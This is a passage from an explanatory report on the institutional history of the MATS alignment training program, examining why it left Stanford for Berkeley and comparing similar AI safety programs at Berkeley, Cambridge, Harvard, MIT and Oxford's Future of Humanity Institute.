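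Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) covers an even wider range of subjects. In 2025 it made Mykel Kochenderfer, another of the center's co-directors, a senior fellow. *HAI Student Affinity Groups Take On Society's Emerging Questions* (2026) describes the institute's program for student groups. HAI or the center might have been able to find rooms for MATS, but there is no sign that anyone asked.

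### The student group that came after MATS

In spring 2022 the student organizers of Stanford EA split off a new group closer to MATS, called Stanford AI Alignment. Talks about AI had drawn students the club had never met, while some existing members felt that the club had become only about AI. Other members were convinced that AI was the most important problem but lacked the skills or opportunities to work on it. MATS was meant to fill much the same gap and had been running under SERI's name for about half a year, but members still lacked these things, so it probably had little presence on campus.

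Mukobi planned to invite students from across the university to an introductory session, put the interested ones into reading groups, and give the most promising regular advice and weekly working sessions until they found jobs. Mukobi estimated that an organizer with ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five advanced members.

Mukobi's main measure of success was the number of students who went into alignment work because of the group. Most of them would have to leave Stanford to do it, since the jobs were mainly elsewhere. Even if the group did very well by this measure, Stanford could therefore have fewer alignment researchers each summer than it had in the spring.

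Mukobi also hoped to put the group under SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, to share in their reputation and connections. It is unclear whether this happened. In June 2023 Mukobi called the group's first academic year quite successful, though it had turned out very differently from the plan. Interest in alignment at Stanford continued after MATS left, and Stanford AI Alignment now aims to do research and build a community there as well as help students into careers.

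### UC Berkeley and the nonprofits around it

UC Berkeley has had a stronger group of professors working on alignment than Stanford. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Longterm Wiki's *CHAI Team* describes a staff drawn from computer science, psychology and cognitive science. Russell also helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Bergerson's SERI project. SERI had no professor like Russell, and Stanford's center had a different emphasis.

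UC Berkeley has also trained doctoral students who left and went on to lead safety nonprofits. Dan Hendrycks, who founded the Center for AI Safety with Zhang, did his doctorate there, as did Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI.

The two universities' spending on AI safety is harder to compare, because neither publishes it. But UC Berkeley researchers seem to have had some of the same administrative problems as SERI. Founders Pledge's 2023 grant to BERI was partly for two UC Berkeley research groups, so they too found it useful to have an outside charity handle some of their money.

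The offices that made Berkeley attractive to MATS belonged to nonprofits. Lightcone ran the first ones. After Lightcone closed its offices in 2023, people could still work at Constellation or at FAR Labs, which FAR.AI runs. Kidd recommended both on the Into AI Safety podcast. AI safety work in Berkeley did not depend on a single organization, and MATS stayed after the Lightcone offices closed.

There is little evidence that MATS moved toward UC Berkeley. The six mentors MATS named in April 2022 do not appear to have held posts there. For the following winter, MATS described itself as a joint initiative of SERI and BERI, supported by Lightcone and Conjecture, none of which is part of UC Berkeley. The closest link is Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley's CHAI, whom MATS once listed among seven past seminar speakers. The other six came from AI companies, nonprofits and Open Philanthropy.

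The pattern was the same in 2026. When MATS advertised its summer program, it named ten organizations that had supplied mentors, none of them a university. For winter 2027, it named three AI companies and two nonprofits. These lists are advertisements, so they favor employers that applicants want to work for. Some academics do mentor, including a protein chemist at Oxford in autumn 2026. But if UC Berkeley had been important to the program, MATS would have had good reason to name it.

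UC Berkeley never had much more of a hold on MATS than Stanford did. It did not employ the staff, own the program or, as far as is known, provide its offices. It may have helped indirectly by training some of the people who ran nearby organizations. But MIRI, one of the most important of these to MATS, was already in Berkeley when Russell founded CHAI.

### What happened at Cambridge, Harvard and MIT

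Programs modeled on SERI have mostly ended up outside universities too. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) ran a summer fellowship that, according to a reader of the EA Forum, received 650 applications for 24 places in 2022. Before the 2023 program, its organizers moved the fellowship to a new nonprofit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and CERI went back to being a student group.

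ERA's announcement says people kept confusing CERI with SERI, BERI and other groups with similar names. It does not mention any trouble with the university. A reader commented that they would have kept "Cambridge" in the name for its prestige, which they thought effective altruists tended to underrate. One of the organizers replied that the new name would make it easier to run a program elsewhere if that seemed worthwhile.

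The Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) has used this freedom less than MATS did. In 2023 it was a fiscally sponsored project of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities and offered fellows desks at its own office in central Cambridge. Open Philanthropy had supported the fellowship under its old name and continued to fund it. Its *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a grant of £661,720.

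The new organization, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), also kept close ties to the university's researchers. Researchers from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave six of the eight talks in its introductory workshop that summer, according to ERA's published program. Edwards of SERI spoke later in the summer on whether climate change is ungovernable. Although ERA had legally left the university, it was still in the same town and drew on many of the same people. MATS had no comparable group of alignment mentors near Stanford.

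ERA has since dropped most of the subjects SERI originally covered. The next Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, from January to March 2027, covers only catastrophic risks from AI. SERI still covers all four of its risks, so the Cambridge program now has more in common with MATS than with SERI, which it was modeled on.

The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, in Massachusetts, was set up outside any university from the start. It began in late 2022 to support student groups at Harvard and MIT and to run a machine learning course. One of its four founders was Jeyapragasan, who had done much of the work of starting SERI. The founders did not explain in their announcement why they chose an outside organization, but a program for students at two universities would have been awkward to put inside either one, and Jeyapragasan had seen at SERI how useful an outside charity could be.

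MIT has one of the strongest computer science departments in the world, but its student group, MIT AI Alignment, still needed outside funding to get an office. Open Philanthropy gave the Boston initiative $143,751 to rent the space.

### The end of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Oxford had a much larger program, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which helped with SERI's 2021 summer internship. FHI opened in 2005 as a three-year project and lasted 19 years. At its peak it had about 40 staff. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave it £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty.

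The Future of Humanity Institute's largest team, which studied AI governance, was the first to leave. It became an independent organization in 2021 to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions, according to Anders Sandberg's *FHI Final Report*. It is now the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose staff have mentored MATS scholars.

In 2020 the faculty had stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring, so much of the £13.3 million went unspent. Sandberg also describes a small grant that took 308 emails to get into an account the institute could use, even though the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

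Former staff disagreed about who was responsible. In comments on *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Pablo, 2024), a post about the report, Carrick Flynn, who had sent the 308 emails, wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, replied that both sides had contributed to the breakdown, and guessed that the director Nick Bostrom's poor handling of the faculty contributed most. In the report, Sandberg also accepts some blame on the institute's behalf, writing that it put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages.

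FHI had a well-known director, money, offices and an established place in its university, but it lacked a good relationship with the people who approve contracts and budgets, and it closed. Such a relationship helps a program last in a university. SERI seems to have had one at CISAC, and it has survived, though it has been much smaller than FHI was.

### How much the comparison says about Stanford

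If most universities lose programs like MATS, its departure is weak evidence about Stanford's hold on AI safety research. Suppose universities with a firm hold lose 80% of such programs and those with a weak hold lose 95%. Someone who thought Stanford was equally likely to have a firm or a weak hold should raise the chance of a weak hold only from 50% to about 54% after learning that MATS had left.

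Those percentages are invented, and there are too few cases to estimate the real ones. The cases are also not independent, because Open Philanthropy funded all of them and their organizers knew one another and copied what worked. Some AI safety groups have stayed at their universities, including CHAI, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, and SERI itself.

Universities are probably better at keeping research groups led by their own professors than training programs whose participants come from elsewhere. Doctoral students need a university to grant their degrees, but a nonprofit could provide the mentor, desk, housing and stipend that a MATS scholar needed. Research groups can also fail at a university, as FHI did, especially if they depend on short-term contracts.

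### Why MATS moved

The best explanation for MATS's move to Berkeley is that mentors already worked in or near the city. Its later expansion also fits this explanation, since MATS chose London, another city with many AI safety researchers, rather than returning to a university.

SERI's lack of a computer science professor may explain why nobody at Stanford tried to keep the program. A professor with an alignment group could have supplied mentors, and perhaps desks, and would have had a personal reason to want scholars nearby. But even that might not have been enough, since Russell had such a group at UC Berkeley, a short distance from MATS's offices, and MATS did not become part of it.

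Student turnover came too late to have caused the move to Berkeley, since Zhang left only after the organizers had announced the summer 2022 program there. It more likely explains why the connection to Stanford faded afterward. Turnover is a common problem for student groups. In *Mistakes I made running an AI safety student group*, someone who ran Oxford's group for a year advises others to plan early for their successors. MATS found successors who were not current Stanford students.

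University administration probably explains why MATS was legally outside Stanford from the beginning, but not why it went to Berkeley, since BERI could have paid for a program in Palo Alto just as easily. There is no public record of Stanford obstructing MATS, let alone anything like Oxford's 308 emails.

Open Philanthropy's preferences had some influence. Its notice of the April 2022 grants, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, lists connecting scholars with "the Berkeley alignment research community" as one of the program's aims. But the notice describes a plan the organizers had already made, and they may have proposed this aim themselves. Open Philanthropy also paid for programs at Stanford, at Oxford, and in Cambridge in both England and Massachusetts, so it did not insist on Berkeley.

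Berkeley's influence may have come more through personal contacts. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the funder regarded MATS as an unknown quantity in the early years, and that it helped to know grantmakers and heads of organizations, whom Kidd had met by moving to Berkeley and going to retreats. Someone running the program from Stanford could have met the same people, but less often.

### The case for a large Stanford role

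The best argument for Stanford's importance is that SERI made MATS easier to start. Before the pilot, Zhang had helped run a research program for 70 people at SERI, which few other students had done. SERI also already had a funder that trusted it and a charity that handled its money. A student with the same idea at a university without SERI would first have had to get similar experience and find a funder and a charity, and might well have given up.

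Stanford's name probably helped MATS too. In late 2021 MATS had no alumni or published research, and it was asking applicants to give up their evenings and a funder to pay them. Applications kept rising after MATS dropped the name, but by then it had its own reputation, so the increase is weak evidence of how much the name helped at the start.

It is less clear how much credit Stanford itself deserves for this. The university did not plan MATS and, as far as is known, did not pay for it, and the pilot's applicants may have cared more about the reputations of the organizers and Hubinger than about Stanford's. But the faculty directors and CISAC had let students with little experience start large projects, one of which became MATS.

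Stanford's weak hold on MATS may have been an advantage. If the university had insisted on owning the program, MATS might have had to stay near campus, accept mostly Stanford students or wait for the university to approve each payment. MATS would then have been easier to call a Stanford success, but it would probably have trained far fewer people.
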